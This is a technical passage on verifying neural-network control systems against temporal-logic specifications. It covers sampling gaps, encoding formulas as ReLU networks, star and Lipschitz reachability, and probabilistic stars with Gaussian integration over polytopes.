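The method was also applied to a car driven by a neural network, with Gaussian uncertainty in its steering and throttle. If the formula is true on the tube of states that starts from some set of parameter values, it holds with at least the probability of that set. A single set centred on the mean values gave a lower bound of 0.853, while random simulation estimated the probability at about 0.98. Adding other parts of the parameter space where the formula is also true would raise the bound. But selective refinement and partitioning can only remove errors that come from coarse sets, so they cannot help with the sign-flipping system, whose two sets were already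 exact.

### Between the sampling instants

A trace of stars covers only discrete time steps, but a physical system keeps moving between them. In the cruise control example, Tran and colleagues obtained the discrete linear model by holding the inputs constant over each 0.1-second period. Its states therefore match the continuous linear model at the sampling instants, but the proof does not cover the times in between. A car at 30 metres per second travels three metres in 0.1 seconds, so an unsafe region two metres long could lie entirely between two sampled positions.

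If a trajectory satisfies "eventually p" or violates "always p" at the sampling instants, it also does so in continuous time. But p can change briefly between samples, so satisfying "always p" or violating "eventually p" at the sampling instants does not guarantee the same result in continuous time.

A nested formula that holds at every sampling step may still fail between steps. Suppose G_[0,40] F_[0,10] p holds at the sampling steps, so that from every step from 0 to 40, p holds at some step within the next 10. At time 3.5, p should hold by time 13.5, but the next sampling step is 4, and the formula guarantees p from there only by step 14. Proving the slightly stronger formula G_[0,40] F_[0,9] p closes this gap, since p then holds by step 13. More generally, for any time t from 0 to 40, measured in steps, p then holds at some instant between t and t + 10.

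For "always" formulas, one remedy is to compute a set containing every state the system passes through between two instants. Kochdumper and Bak take the convex hull of the reachable sets at the start and end of the time step, which joins the two sets with straight lines, then enlarge it to allow for varying inputs and the curvature of the real trajectories. This construction preserves the factors, apart from the error terms, so the check over shared variables still works. Besset and colleagues obtain similar enclosures for nonlinear systems by numerical integration with guaranteed error bounds. Larger integration steps take less time to compute but give coarser enclosures, and the steps that suit the dynamics may not match the times in the formula.

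RTL treats time as an alternating sequence of instants and open intervals, with a reachable set for each. To prove "always ρ" during an open interval, the algorithm checks that ρ holds on the interval's whole reachable set. "Eventually ρ" requires the same check, because the set doesn't show whether a trajectory moves from one part of it to another. *Formal synthesis of closed-form sampled-data controllers for nonlinear continuous-time systems* (2020) applies this scheme to controllers that act only at sampling instants while the plant runs continuously, and assumes that all interval bounds in the formula are multiples of a common time step.

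Roehm and colleagues point out that methods which only sample time need additional assumptions about what happens between samples. One such assumption is that the quantity μ(x) in the predicate μ(x) ≥ 0 never changes faster than L per second. If the samples are h seconds apart, every moment between two samples is at most h/2 seconds from the nearer one, so μ(x) can fall at most Lh/2 below the lower of the two sampled values. Proving μ(x) ≥ Lh/2 at every sample therefore proves μ(x) ≥ 0 at all times between the first sample and the last.

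For the cruise controller, μ = D_rel − 10 − 1.4·v_ego changes at the rate v_lead − v_ego − 1.4·a_ego, where a_ego is the acceleration of the following car. If the speeds never differ by more than 10 metres per second and a_ego stays between −5 and 5 metres per second squared, L is 17 metres per second. With h = 0.1, the sampled gap needs an extra margin of 0.85 metres. Both bounds must also hold between samples, and showing this requires either a physical limit or a rough interval enclosure.

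For a linear plant, checking extra instants between controller samples can reduce this margin. The controller's command stays constant between samples, so the state at any fixed time in between is still a linear function of the same α. Adding nine intermediate instants per period cuts the margin from 0.85 metres to 0.085. The network does not run at those instants, so they create no new ReLU splits, and the only extra work is checking roughly ten times as many inequalities.

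## How does encoding the formula as a neural network bound its robustness?

Linear programming over the shared predicate variables shows whether any trajectory violates a formula. Another way to check the formula is to find its lowest robustness over all starting states. Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties*, do this by building one large neural network that takes a starting state as input and outputs the formula's robustness on the trajectory from that state. Star reachability then gives the range of outputs over all starting states. If the lower end of this range is positive, the formula holds from every starting state with at least that margin. Tran and colleagues describe the method as the first to verify closed loops with learned components against STL.

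The joined network consists of a trajectory network, which computes the states x₀, …, x_K, and a formula network, which turns those states into a single number.

### Minimum and maximum as ReLU neurons

Once the length of the trajectory is fixed, robustness is a nest of minima and maxima over predicate values such as x₀ − 0.5 and x₁ − 0.5. One ReLU neuron is enough to compare two numbers:

min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)
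max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)

If a ≥ b, the neuron outputs a − b, so the formulas return b and a. If a < b, it outputs zero, and they return a and b. Both formulas are exact.

Hashemi and colleagues use a longer version with four neurons, based on the identity min(a, b) = ½(a + b) − ½|a − b|. The neurons compute ReLU(a + b), ReLU(−a − b), ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), and the output adds these with weights ½, −½, −½ and −½. For the maximum, the last two weights are +½. (The formula printed for the maximum has its two weight matrices in the wrong order.)

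The two versions always compute the same number, but one can be harder to analyse than the other. Exact star reachability splits on every neuron whose sign is uncertain, so the four-neuron version also splits where a + b changes sign, which doesn't affect which number is smaller. The triangle relaxation is also less precise for the four-neuron version. Suppose a and b range independently over [−1, 1]. At a = b = 0, the true minimum is 0, but the relaxation allows any value from −1 to 0 for the one-neuron version and any value from −1.5 to 0.5 for the four-neuron version.

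The ReLU encoding computes the minimum and maximum exactly, but training methods often replace them with smooth approximations, which suit gradient-based optimisation. *STLCG++* describes one that replaces the maximum with (1/τ) log Σ exp(τxᵢ), which approaches the true maximum as τ grows. For two or more numbers, this approximation is always larger than the true maximum, so it can make a violated "eventually" formula look satisfied. In the sign-flipping system, the start α = 0 gives the predicate values −0.5 and −0.5 for "eventually x ≥ 0.5". The robustness is therefore −0.5, but with τ = 1 the approximation gives −0.5 + log 2, or about 0.19.

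### From formula to network

Hashemi and colleagues call the formula network STL2NN. The formula alone determines its weights, so it needs no training. They first move all negations inwards to the predicates, which are linear functions of the state. The network's first layer evaluates each predicate at each step, and the later layers follow the structure of the formula, with a minimum or maximum in place of each operator. In their definition of "φ until ψ", φ must hold from the current step through the step before ψ becomes true.

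To find the minimum of many numbers, the network takes the smaller of each pair, then repeats this with the results until one number remains. A number left without a pair passes to the next layer through a neuron that copies its input. Copying neurons also carry forward any value that only a deeper layer needs.

One of the paper's formulas, for an adaptive cruise controller, shows how the size grows:

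G_[0,50] (D_rel < 10 + 1.4·v_ego ⟹ F_[0,3] D_rel > 12 + 1.4·v_ego)

The formula requires that whenever the gap to the car in front is too short, it must exceed a slightly larger threshold within three steps. Since "if A then B" means "not A, or B", the requirement at each step is encoded as a maximum. For each of the 51 steps in the outer window (0 to 50), taking the maximum over the four possible recovery steps requires three comparisons in two layers, and including the "not A" part adds one comparison and one layer. The minimum over all 51 steps then takes 50 comparisons in six layers. The total is 254 comparisons in nine layers, the depth that Hashemi and colleagues report. Extending the outer window to steps 0 to 100 nearly doubles the comparisons, to 504, but adds only one layer. The depth of the formula network grows with the logarithm of the trajectory's length and in proportion to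 the size of the formula.

### Unrolling the closed loop

The trajectory network contains one block for each time step. Each block applies the controller to the latest state, then the plant model to that state and the resulting command. It also copies all the earlier states, because the formula may compare states from different steps. Each block therefore outputs one more state than the last, and Hashemi and colleagues call the network a trapezium because it widens in this way.

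The part that simulates the controller and the cars is much deeper than the formula network. The cruise controller has three hidden layers of 20 neurons, and a learned model of the two cars has two hidden layers of 10, so each transition between steps adds five layers and 80 ReLU neurons. The formula depends on steps 0 to 53, so the 53 transitions add 265 layers and 4,240 ReLU neurons. Both numbers grow in proportion to the horizon. If every layer copies all the earlier states, the number of copying neurons grows with the square of the horizon and comes to about 43,000 here. Copying is linear, so these neurons take up memory but never split a star.

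On each branch, the output of the trajectory network is a single star. Its centre stacks c₀, …, c_K vertically, its generator matrix does the same with V₀, …, V_K, and its predicate is P. This star is the trace of stars in another form, so it preserves the link between states at different steps. The formula network then splits the branch wherever the outcome of a comparison depends on α. On each final piece, one predicate at one step determines the robustness, which is therefore an affine function r₀ + rᵀα. Two linear programs give its minimum and maximum.

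### The range in the sign-flipping system

For "eventually within steps 0 to 1, x ≥ 0.5", the two predicate values are a = α − 0.5 and b = −α − 0.5. The formula network computes

ρ = b + ReLU(a − b) = −α − 0.5 + ReLU(2α).

The comparison adds no new split because 2α changes sign at α = 0, where the controller has already split the stars. The neuron is active for α ≥ 0, giving ρ = α − 0.5, and inactive for α ≤ 0, giving ρ = −α − 0.5. Over both branches, ρ = |α| − 0.5, with range [−0.5, 0.5].

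The lower end of the range is negative and occurs at α = 0, which matches the violation that the linear programs found earlier. The upper end is positive, so the formula holds from other starts. Adding ρ ≥ 0 to the predicates of the final pieces shows how many starts satisfy the formula, which the range alone does not. This gives α ≥ 0.5 on one branch and α ≤ −0.5 on the other.

The approximate method can fail to verify a formula that holds with a clear margin. For example, "eventually x ≥ −0.2" has robustness |α| + 0.2, which ranges from 0.2 to 1.2. When triangles replace the controller's two neurons and the comparison neuron, the computed range is about [−0.13, 1.7]. The lower end is negative, so the result is "unknown".

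### What the star experiments found

Hashemi and colleagues tested star reachability on two small nonlinear systems and the cruise controller. In the two-dimensional system, the state must reach a target region between steps 75 and 100 while avoiding two other regions. The three-dimensional system has a similar task, but the state must reach the target between steps 35 and 50. All runs used a single process and treated the starting set as a whole. The plant is a learned ReLU network except in the last row.

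| System | Last step | Exact range and time | Approximate range and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional | 100 | 0.0150 to 0.0161, 1,167 s | −0.0319 to 0.0256, 35 s |
| Three-dimensional | 50 | 0.00576 to 0.00581, 1,903 s | −0.0308 to 0.0136, 43 s |
| Cruise control, learned plant | 53 | 15.91 to 38.47, 260 s | 11.69 to 41.66, 24 s |
| Cruise control, linear plant | 53 | 17.09 to 38.96, 139 s | 17.09 to 38.97, 5.5 s |

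The exact method proved all four. The approximate method was 11 to 44 times faster, but it could not decide the two reach-avoid formulas, whose true margins are smaller than its error. For the cruise controller, its error hardly mattered with the linear plant, but it reached about four metres with the learned plant, where each step adds 20 neurons that the method must relax.

The cruise controller's robustness is at least 17, which means the recovery part of its formula never applies. If the gap fell below the safe distance of 10 + 1.4·v_ego at some step, this robustness would require the gap to exceed 12 + 1.4·v_ego by at least 17 metres within three steps. The difference between the gap and the safe distance would have to grow by more than 19 metres in 0.3 seconds, which these cars cannot do. The proof therefore shows that the cars always keep a safe distance, but not how the controller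 would recover from a short gap.

Another test measured the effect of the formula's complexity. The plant model and the controller had eight ReLU neurons each, and the object had to visit several regions in order, each within a time window after the last. The proof took 78 seconds with two regions, 1,955 with three and 2,369 with four. Between two and three regions, the trajectory network grew only from 64 layers to 70, so the comparisons in the formula network probably account for most of the increase in proof time. The number of possible timetables for the visits rose from 20 to 120. Moving the last window of the four-region formula one step later made the formula false for some starting states. The exact method found a robustness range of −0.327 to 0.104 and rejected the formula in 1,023 seconds.

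Exact analysis can take exponential time in the worst case. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* points out that any instance of 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, can be encoded as a network verification problem, but the encoding represents the logical variables as network inputs. Most of these benchmarks have only a few inputs. With two inputs, each neuron in the first layer changes sign along a line in the plane, so 30 neurons divide the plane into at most 466 regions, rather than 2³⁰. Later layers divide these regions further, so the total can still become large.

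Dividing the starting set keeps the number of stars in each run manageable. A linear plant with two state variables and a controller with three hidden layers of 30 neurons had to enter and stay in a series of shrinking regions over 60 steps. The last two regions were too small for the approximate method. Hashemi and colleagues divided the starting set, a 10-by-10 square, into 25 smaller squares and proved the formula on each with the exact method. The lowest robustness was 0.18. Single squares took between 5.8 and 3,199 seconds, for a total of 4.3 hours. Tran and colleagues' later method, ProbStar Temporal Logic, needs no formula network and was faster in their own comparison on the cruise controller.

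### When the plant is a learned model

A ReLU model of a nonlinear plant is piecewise affine, like the controller, so it preserves the dependence between states at different time steps. Exact star reachability then works on the whole closed loop and requires only data from the plant, not its equations.

However, the proof applies to the learned model, not to the plant. Hashemi and colleagues generated between 1 and 1.5 million transitions from the equations of each system in the table, trained the models to predict the next state, and did not bound the remaining error. Because the robustness is computed from the predicate values using minima and maxima, it changes by at most e if no predicate value changes by more than e. The proof for the two-dimensional system therefore also holds for the original equations if the model's errors change every predicate value by less than 0.015 throughout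 the 100 steps.

This condition is hard to meet because errors accumulate. Suppose a predicate measures a single coordinate and the model's prediction is off by at most δ at each step. If the closed loop never increases the distance between two trajectories, the error after 100 steps is at most 100δ, so δ must be below 0.00015. If the loop can increase that distance by 5% at every step, δ must be below about 0.000006. The cruise controller's margin of almost 16 metres leaves far more room for error.

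### Lipschitz bounds for other activation functions

Exact star reachability does not apply to smooth activation functions such as tanh. For these, Hashemi and colleagues developed Lip-Verify, which combines simulations with a bound on how quickly the robustness can change. The bound is a Lipschitz constant L, meaning that moving the start by a distance s within a box of starting states changes the robustness by at most Ls. Let r be the lowest robustness at the corners of the box and d the length of its diagonal. Every start in the box is within d of the corner with robustness r, so its robustness is at least r − Ld. If r > Ld, the formula holds throughout the box.

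Lip-Verify divides the starting set into boxes and simulates the system from their corners. A corner with negative robustness is a counterexample. If r > Ld, the formula holds throughout the box. Otherwise, the algorithm divides the box and tries again. For "eventually x ≥ −0.2" in the sign-flipping system, L is 1, and repeated halving proves the formula with eight intervals. The smallest intervals are next to α = 0, where the margin is lowest. With a loose bound of L = 10, the proof would need several dozen intervals.

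Computing a good L is the expensive part. Over the inputs that a neuron can receive, the slope of its activation function lies between two numbers, m and M. If the neuron's inputs on two trajectories differ by δp and its outputs by δz, then

(δz − mδp)(Mδp − δz) ≥ 0.

The algorithm gives each of these inequalities a non-negative weight and adds them up. It uses semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, to find the smallest L that the weighted sum can prove. To find m and M, it first needs bounds on each neuron's input. For the trajectory network, Hashemi and colleagues obtained these bounds from the CROWN library, which bounds networks with linear functions. They used approximate stars for the formula network.

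They tested Lip-Verify on three systems with tanh controllers:

- In a small two-dimensional system, the state had to visit one region and then another. None of the first four squares passed. Eight of the next 16 did, and so did all 32 pieces of the remaining eight. The proof took 90 seconds.
- A linear plant whose dynamics vary with time had to satisfy five timed conditions over 50 steps. The team divided the starting set into 64 parts, which took about six minutes each.
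- A learned model of a quadrotor had to reach one of two regions within 20 steps while avoiding a third. Most of the 64 parts took about 40 minutes, but a few slow ones raised the average to 125 minutes, or more than five days of computing in total.

Hashemi and colleagues describe Lip-Verify as sound and complete, but it is not complete when the lowest robustness is exactly zero, because it then runs forever. This happens for "eventually x ≥ 0" in the sign-flipping system, where the boxes that touch α = 0 never pass and no corner ever fails. The method accepts general nonlinear plants in principle, but when the team tried plants given by nonlinear differential equations, the computed Lipschitz constants were too large to give a conclusive result.

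For smooth activation functions, another option is a tool that bounds the network's output directly, and Hashemi and colleagues suggest CROWN. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a successor to CROWN, writes the controller, the plant and the condition to be proved as one graph of simple operations, and encloses each operation between linear bounds. *Closing the Loop* (2026) also unrolls the feedback system into one graph, and it encloses the plant's own nonlinear functions instead of training a network to replace them. When the bounds are too loose, it can refine these enclosures as well as split neurons. A formula network consists only of affine maps and ReLU neurons, so it could be attached to such a graph. A positive lower bound on the robustness would then hold for the plant's discrete-time equations rather than for a learned model of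 them.

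## What is a probabilistic star and how is its probability computed?

In the sign-flipping system, "eventually x ≥ 0.5" holds from some starting states and fails from others, so the probability that it fails depends on how likely each starting state is. Tran and colleagues built StarV partly to compute such probabilities. It uses a version of the star set called a probabilistic star, or ProbStar, in which the predicate variables follow a Gaussian distribution.

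Tran (2025), in *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems*, writes a ProbStar as ⟨c, V, P, 𝒩⟩. The centre c, the generators V and the predicate P, which stands for Cα ≤ d, are the same as in an ordinary star. The new part, 𝒩, is a Gaussian distribution for α with mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ. The probability of the ProbStar X is

Pr(X) = Pr(Cα ≤ d), where α ~ N(μ, Σ).

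A Gaussian extends to infinity in every direction, and the predicate defines a polytope. Pr(X) is the Gaussian's probability mass inside that polytope. When X is the set of starting states, Pr(X) is the input probability.

Suppose a car's initial speed lies between 25.2 and 25.5 metres per second. An engineer could model it with a mean of 25.35 and a standard deviation of 0.05, which puts both limits three standard deviations from the mean and gives an input probability of 0.9973. For the sign-flipping system, let α have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, with the same limits of −1 and 1 as before. These limits are two standard deviations from the mean, so the input probability is Φ(2) − Φ(−2) = 0.9545, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z.

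### How probability moves through the network

An affine map leaves the predicate and the distribution of α unchanged, so the probability stays the same. After one step of the sign-flipping system, the state is −α instead of α, and the new ProbStar still has probability 0.9545.

Intersecting a ProbStar with a half-space adds an inequality on α. This cannot enlarge the polytope, so the probability falls or stays the same. For example, the condition x₀ ≥ 0.5 restricts α to values from 0.5 to 1, which have probability Φ(2) − Φ(1) = 0.1359.

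A ReLU split divides the polytope and its probability between two branches. In the sign-flipping system, the branches α ≥ 0 and α ≤ 0 each receive 0.4772, which add up to 0.9545 before rounding. Both branches contain the boundary α = 0, but a Gaussian with an invertible covariance matrix gives any flat boundary probability zero, so nothing is counted twice. The same holds for every later split, so the probabilities of all the exact branches add up to the input probability.

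Keeping the distribution on α rather than on the states avoids two problems. First, ReLU(x) maps the whole branch α ≤ 0 to the point 0, so that point has probability 0.4772. No density over the output can describe this, but the ProbStar's probability is still an ordinary integral over α. Second, different branches can produce the same outputs. A network that computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) maps both branches onto [0, 1]. The two output sets are identical but come from different starting states, so the probability of the interval is 0.9545 rather than 0.4772.

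To find the probability of a violation, StarV intersects each output ProbStar with the unsafe half-space hᵀx ≤ g and adds up the results:

Pr(violation) = Σⱼ Pr(Cⱼα ≤ dⱼ and hᵀVⱼα ≤ g − hᵀcⱼ).

Here j runs over the branches.

The triangle relaxation cannot be used to compute probabilities this way because it introduces a new predicate variable for each uncertain neuron and limits the variable's range without determining its distribution. Giving the variable a Gaussian distribution would add randomness that the network does not have. StarV therefore offers the triangle relaxation for yes-or-no verification, but computes probabilities only with exact splits, optionally leaving out unlikely branches. This limits the probabilistic mode to piecewise linear activation functions, such as ReLU, leaky ReLU and the saturating linear function.

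Other methods give up exact propagation for generality. Tran and colleagues describe one by Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas that propagates a confidence ellipsoid (a region that contains a Gaussian input with a chosen probability) through the network. It replaces each ReLU with quadratic constraints and uses semidefinite programming to find an ellipsoid for the output. Another method, by Goubault and Putot, gives guaranteed bounds for much more general input uncertainties than a truncated Gaussian.

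### Probability inside and outside the input set

The value 0.1359 for x₀ ≥ 0.5 is a raw probability. It is the probability that the Gaussian produces a value that is both inside the input set and at least 0.5. If the starting state certainly lies in the input set, the relevant number is the conditional probability,

0.1359 / 0.9545 = 0.1424.

Tran's definition Pr(X) = Pr(Cα ≤ d) gives the raw probability, so a property that holds from every state in the input set has probability 0.9545 in this example, not 1. It is simplest to keep raw probabilities during the analysis, so that the branch probabilities add up correctly, and divide by the input probability once at the end.

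If the starting state can fall outside the input set, the analysis covers only part of the distribution. The probability of starting outside the set is 1 − 0.9545 = 0.0455. Without analyzing those states, we know only that the probability of x₀ ≥ 0.5 is between 0.1359 and 0.1359 + 0.0455 = 0.1814. In this simple case, the unrestricted Gaussian gives 0.1587. StarV reports such a minimum and maximum alongside the raw result.

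| Assumption about the starting state | Probability of x₀ ≥ 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Raw: it lies in [−1, 1] and satisfies the condition | 0.1359 |
| Conditional: it certainly lies in [−1, 1] | 0.1424 |
| Unrestricted, with nothing known outside [−1, 1] | 0.1359 to 0.1814 |

The right choice depends on why the input set has limits. If a mechanical stop keeps a joint angle between two values, the conditional probability is appropriate, provided the truncated Gaussian describes the angle well. If the limits only mark where the analysis stops, the unrestricted range is appropriate. In both cases, the raw probability of a violation can be too low to use as an upper bound on risk.

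The choice matters most when violations are rare. For the ACAS Xu networks, Tran and colleagues report an input probability of 0.986574 on two of the properties. This equals 0.9973⁵, the probability that five independent inputs all fall within three standard deviations of their means. The remaining 1.3 percent lies outside the input set and was not analyzed. On one network the raw violation probability is about 0.000009, but the maximum is 0.0134, almost all of it from states outside the input set.

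### The integral

Each branch leaves one numerical task, which is to integrate the Gaussian density over a polytope:

Pr(X) = ∫ (2π)^(−m/2) · det(Σ)^(−1/2) · exp(−½(α − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(α − μ)) dα, over all α with Cα ≤ d.

Here m is the number of predicate variables. A change of variables simplifies the density. Choose a matrix S with SSᵀ = Σ and write α = μ + Sz. The entries of z are then independent standard normal variables, and the predicate becomes

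(CS)z ≤ d − Cμ.

In the running example, S = 0.5, so the limits −1 ≤ α ≤ 1 become −2 ≤ z ≤ 2. Any correlation between the original variables now appears in the slopes of the polytope's faces.

The probability of some polytopes is simple to compute. A single inequality aᵀα ≤ b has probability Φ((b − aᵀμ)/√(aᵀΣa)), because aᵀα is Gaussian. The probability of a box in z is the product of one interval probability per variable. However, ReLU splits usually add slanted faces, which make the allowed range of one variable depend on the others, and in general no closed formula exists for such a region.

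Numerical integration on a grid soon takes too much computation as variables are added. With 100 points per variable, it needs 10,000 points for two variables and ten billion for five. Plain random sampling avoids this growth but needs many samples when the probability is small. Estimating a probability of one in a million to within about ten percent takes around 100 million samples, because on average only one sample in a million lands in the region. Regions also tend to become less likely as variables are added, since a point must satisfy more conditions at once.

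An efficient algorithm that computes these probabilities exactly in every case is unlikely to exist. Computing the exact volume of a polytope from its inequalities is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Exact Gaussian probabilities are no easier to compute, because a very wide Gaussian is almost constant across a polytope. The network adds another difficulty, since counting the inputs that violate a property is #P-complete, as Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) note in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*. For ProbStars, this difficulty takes the form of a large number of branches.

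Exact splits keep the dimension of each integral low because they add inequalities to the predicate but no variables. The number of predicate variables, m, therefore stays equal to the number of uncertain quantities at the start. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons, but its ProbStars require integrals over at most five variables.

### Estimating the integral

Tran writes the restricted density in standard normal variables as

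f(z) = (1/ℓ) · exp(−½zᵀz) when lb ≤ Cz ≤ ub, and zero otherwise.

*The Normal Law Under Linear Restrictions* (Botev, 2016) uses this same form to introduce an estimator called minimax tilting. (Both versions omit the constant factor (2π)^(−m/2), so ℓ must absorb it for the density to integrate to one.) The shared formula does not identify the algorithm, and neither Tran's slides nor the StarV tool paper specifies which routine evaluates the integral. Botev's method builds on an older one by Alan Genz, which Botev describes as the default in Fortran, Matlab and R.

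Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normal variables, each restricted to between −1 and 1, and a ReLU split leaves the branch where z₁ + z₂ ≥ 0. By symmetry, this branch has half the probability of the square −1 ≤ z₁, z₂ ≤ 1, or 0.6827²/2 = 0.2330. Genz's method estimates this probability by handling one variable at a time.

1. Find the range of z₁, which is [−1, 1], and its probability, 0.6827.
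2. Draw z₁ from the Gaussian within this range. Suppose the draw is 0.5.
3. Find the range of z₂ for this z₁. It must be at least −0.5 and at most 1, which has probability 0.5328.
4. Multiply the probabilities to get 0.6827 × 0.5328 = 0.3637.
5. Repeat with new draws and average the products.

A draw of z₁ = −0.5 would leave only the range from 0.5 to 1 for z₂ and give 0.1023. The average of these two products happens to be exactly 0.2330. Plain sampling scores each draw as 0 or 1, while Genz's method computes the probability of a whole interval for each variable, so its results usually vary much less. With more variables, a rotation of the coordinates first arranges the inequalities so that each range depends only on earlier variables.

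Botev's formulation assumes that the rows of the constraint matrix are linearly independent, so there can be no more two-sided inequalities than variables. ProbStars often break this assumption, because the input limits already provide one inequality per variable and the splits add more. The two-variable branch, for example, has three inequalities. The one-at-a-time method can still work if it combines every inequality that limits the current variable, as in step 3, where the upper limit came from the input set and the lower limit from the split. In larger problems the combined range may be empty, and the draw then contributes zero.

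The average of n products has an approximate 95 percent confidence interval of ±1.96·s/√n, where s is their sample standard deviation. Botev warns that this interval can be misleading. If most of the probability comes from regions that the draws rarely reach, the products in a sample may all be small and similar. Then s is small and the interval is narrow, even though the estimate is far too low.

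Minimax tilting shifts the mean of each variable's sampling distribution towards the places that matter and corrects the products for the shift. If τ is the vector of shifts and [lₖ, uₖ] is the range of zₖ given the earlier variables, the logarithm of one corrected product is

ψ(z; τ) = −zᵀτ + ½τᵀτ + Σₖ ln[Φ(uₖ − τₖ) − Φ(lₖ − τₖ)].

Botev chooses the τ that minimises the maximum of ψ over the polytope. He proves that this problem has a unique solution, which concave optimisation can find. The value of exp(ψ) at the solution is also a guaranteed upper bound on the probability, because the probability is the mean of the corrected products and cannot exceed the largest of them.

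In the two-variable branch, a larger z₁ leaves more room for z₂. Without a shift, the largest possible product is 0.4661, at z₁ = 1, which is twice the true probability. Shifting the mean of z₁ to about 0.88 reduces the largest product to about 0.269. A lower maximum also reduces the number of draws needed for a guaranteed confidence interval. By Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of bounded random numbers, an interval of ±ε with confidence 1 − δ needs at most

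n = ln(2/δ) · U² / (2ε²)

draws, rounded up, where U is the largest possible product. For ε = 0.001 and 95 percent confidence, this is about 134,000 draws with the shift and 401,000 without it.

Botev compared the two methods on regions where every coordinate of a negatively correlated Gaussian had to lie between 0.5 and 1. He estimated the relative error from twelve independent repetitions.

| Variables | Probability | Error, Genz | Error, minimax tilting |
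|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0149 | 0.0004% | 0.00004% |
| 5 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.08% | 0.002% |
| 10 | 8.56 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 1.78 × 10⁻³⁸ | 37% | 0.03% |
| 50 | 2.14 × 10⁻¹⁵³ | no result | 0.06% |

With five variables, as in ACAS Xu, both methods are accurate on this test. Minimax tilting matters more when there are many variables or the region is far into the tail of the Gaussian. Botev proves that the relative error of minimax tilting tends to zero as a region moves further into the tail, except for covariance matrices with a special structure. The two methods differ less on more probable regions. On 100 random correlation matrices with 100 variables, where each variable only had to exceed −0.5, the median errors were 0.17 percent for minimax tilting and 1 percent for Genz's method.

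Botev also gives a lower bound that does not depend on random draws. Together with the upper bound, it places the five-variable probability in the table between 2.4505 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.48 × 10⁻⁶. *Truncated Normal Distribution Toolbox*, by Belzile and Botev, documents an R package that returns an estimate and the upper bound. A verifier could report such bounds for each ProbStar, but the StarV tool paper gives probabilities to six significant figures without an error estimate. StarV's exact mode computes the probability of each branch numerically, so "exact" refers to the branches, which cover every start in the input set and overlap only at their boundaries.

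When a verifier adds up the probabilities of many branches, it matters whether the error bound on each is relative or absolute. If every probability is within one percent of its true value, so is the sum, since all the terms are positive. But if the routine guarantees only an absolute error of at most 10⁻⁷ per branch, and a thousand branches each have probability 10⁻⁹, the errors can add up to a hundred times the true total.

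### Leaving out unlikely branches

Exact analysis can produce hundreds of thousands of ProbStars, most with tiny probabilities. StarV's approximate mode therefore drops any intermediate ProbStar whose probability is below a threshold p_f. It computes these probabilities as the analysis moves through the network, and does not analyse the later branches of the ProbStars it drops.

If the dropped ProbStars have total probability q and the violations found in the remaining branches have total probability p, the raw violation probability lies between p and p + q, because some, all or none of the starting states in the dropped ProbStars may lead to a violation. If the starting state can also fall outside the input set, the upper limit rises by one minus the input probability.

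Suppose the unsafe condition in the running example is x₀ ≥ 0.5, a neuron splits the input set at α = 0.8, and p_f is 0.05. The piece from 0.8 to 1 has probability 0.0320, which is below p_f, so StarV would drop it. The other piece contains the violations from 0.5 to 0.8, which have probability 0.1039. The bounds are therefore 0.1039 and 0.1039 + 0.0320 = 0.1359. The upper bound is exact because every state in the dropped piece violates the requirement. If the unsafe condition were x₀ ≤ −0.5 instead, the dropped piece would contain no violations, so the bounds would be 0.1359 and 0.1680, and the lower bound would be exact.

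The threshold limits the number of ProbStars StarV has to keep. The branches at any stage have a total probability of at most 1, so with p_f = 10⁻⁵ at most 100,000 of them can reach the threshold. On one ACAS Xu network, this threshold reduced the number of output sets from 376,352 to 4,874. But p_f limits only the probability of each dropped set, not their total. Ten thousand dropped sets with probabilities just below 10⁻⁵ have a total probability of almost 0.1, which makes the upper bound nearly useless for a rare violation. In an extreme case, 17 rounds of equal splits would produce 131,072 branches with probabilities of at most 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ each, all below the threshold. Limiting q would directly control the gap between the bounds.

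Filtering also takes time, since each check requires another integral. Tran and colleagues acknowledge this, but they still measured speed-ups of up to ten times on ACAS Xu. A quick test could avoid some of the integrals. The probability of a polytope cannot exceed that of any one of its inequalities, and the formula for a single inequality is quick to evaluate. If it gives a value below p_f, the verifier can drop the ProbStar without computing the integral, as long as it adds that value to q in place of the unknown true probability.

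Filtering removes states that the system can reach. Even if none of the remaining sets touches the unsafe region, the analysis therefore doesn't prove safety, only that the raw probability of a violation is at most q. Tran and colleagues call the filtered analysis over-approximate, but it differs from the triangle relaxation, which adds unreachable states.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, also compute a guaranteed range, but they divide the input space directly instead of following the network's branches. Their method samples points near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs and uses regression trees to divide the space into pieces. It then looks for pieces that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and uses probability to decide which of the others to refine first. A standard regression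 tree cuts along one coordinate at a time, which produces boxes. If the inputs are independent, the probability of a box is a product of interval probabilities, so no integral over a slanted polytope is needed. However, boxes can only approximate a slanted boundary, and the pieces that remain undecided widen the range, as StarV's dropped branches do.

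## How is the probability of satisfying a temporal formula computed?

The condition x₀ ≥ 0.5 concerns one step, so its probability is that of one ProbStar intersected with one half-space. A temporal formula refers to several steps. Its probability is the probability that α lies in the satisfaction set, which is the set of α values whose trajectories satisfy the formula. This set is often a union of several polytopes. Tran and colleagues compute the probability with ProbStar Temporal Logic (ProbStarTL), which they introduced in 2025 and built into StarV.

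In the sign-flipping system, "eventually within steps 0 to 1, x ≥ 0.5" holds if α ≥ 0.5 or α ≤ −0.5. These two pieces don't overlap, and each has raw probability 0.1359, so the formula has raw probability 0.2718. If the starting state is certain to lie in [−1, 1], dividing by the input probability of 0.9545 gives 0.2848. For other formulas, the main task is to find the pieces and add up their probabilities without counting any trajectory twice.

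### Syntax and semantics

Tran gives the grammar as

φ ::= μ_{p,q} | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | ○φ | □_I φ.

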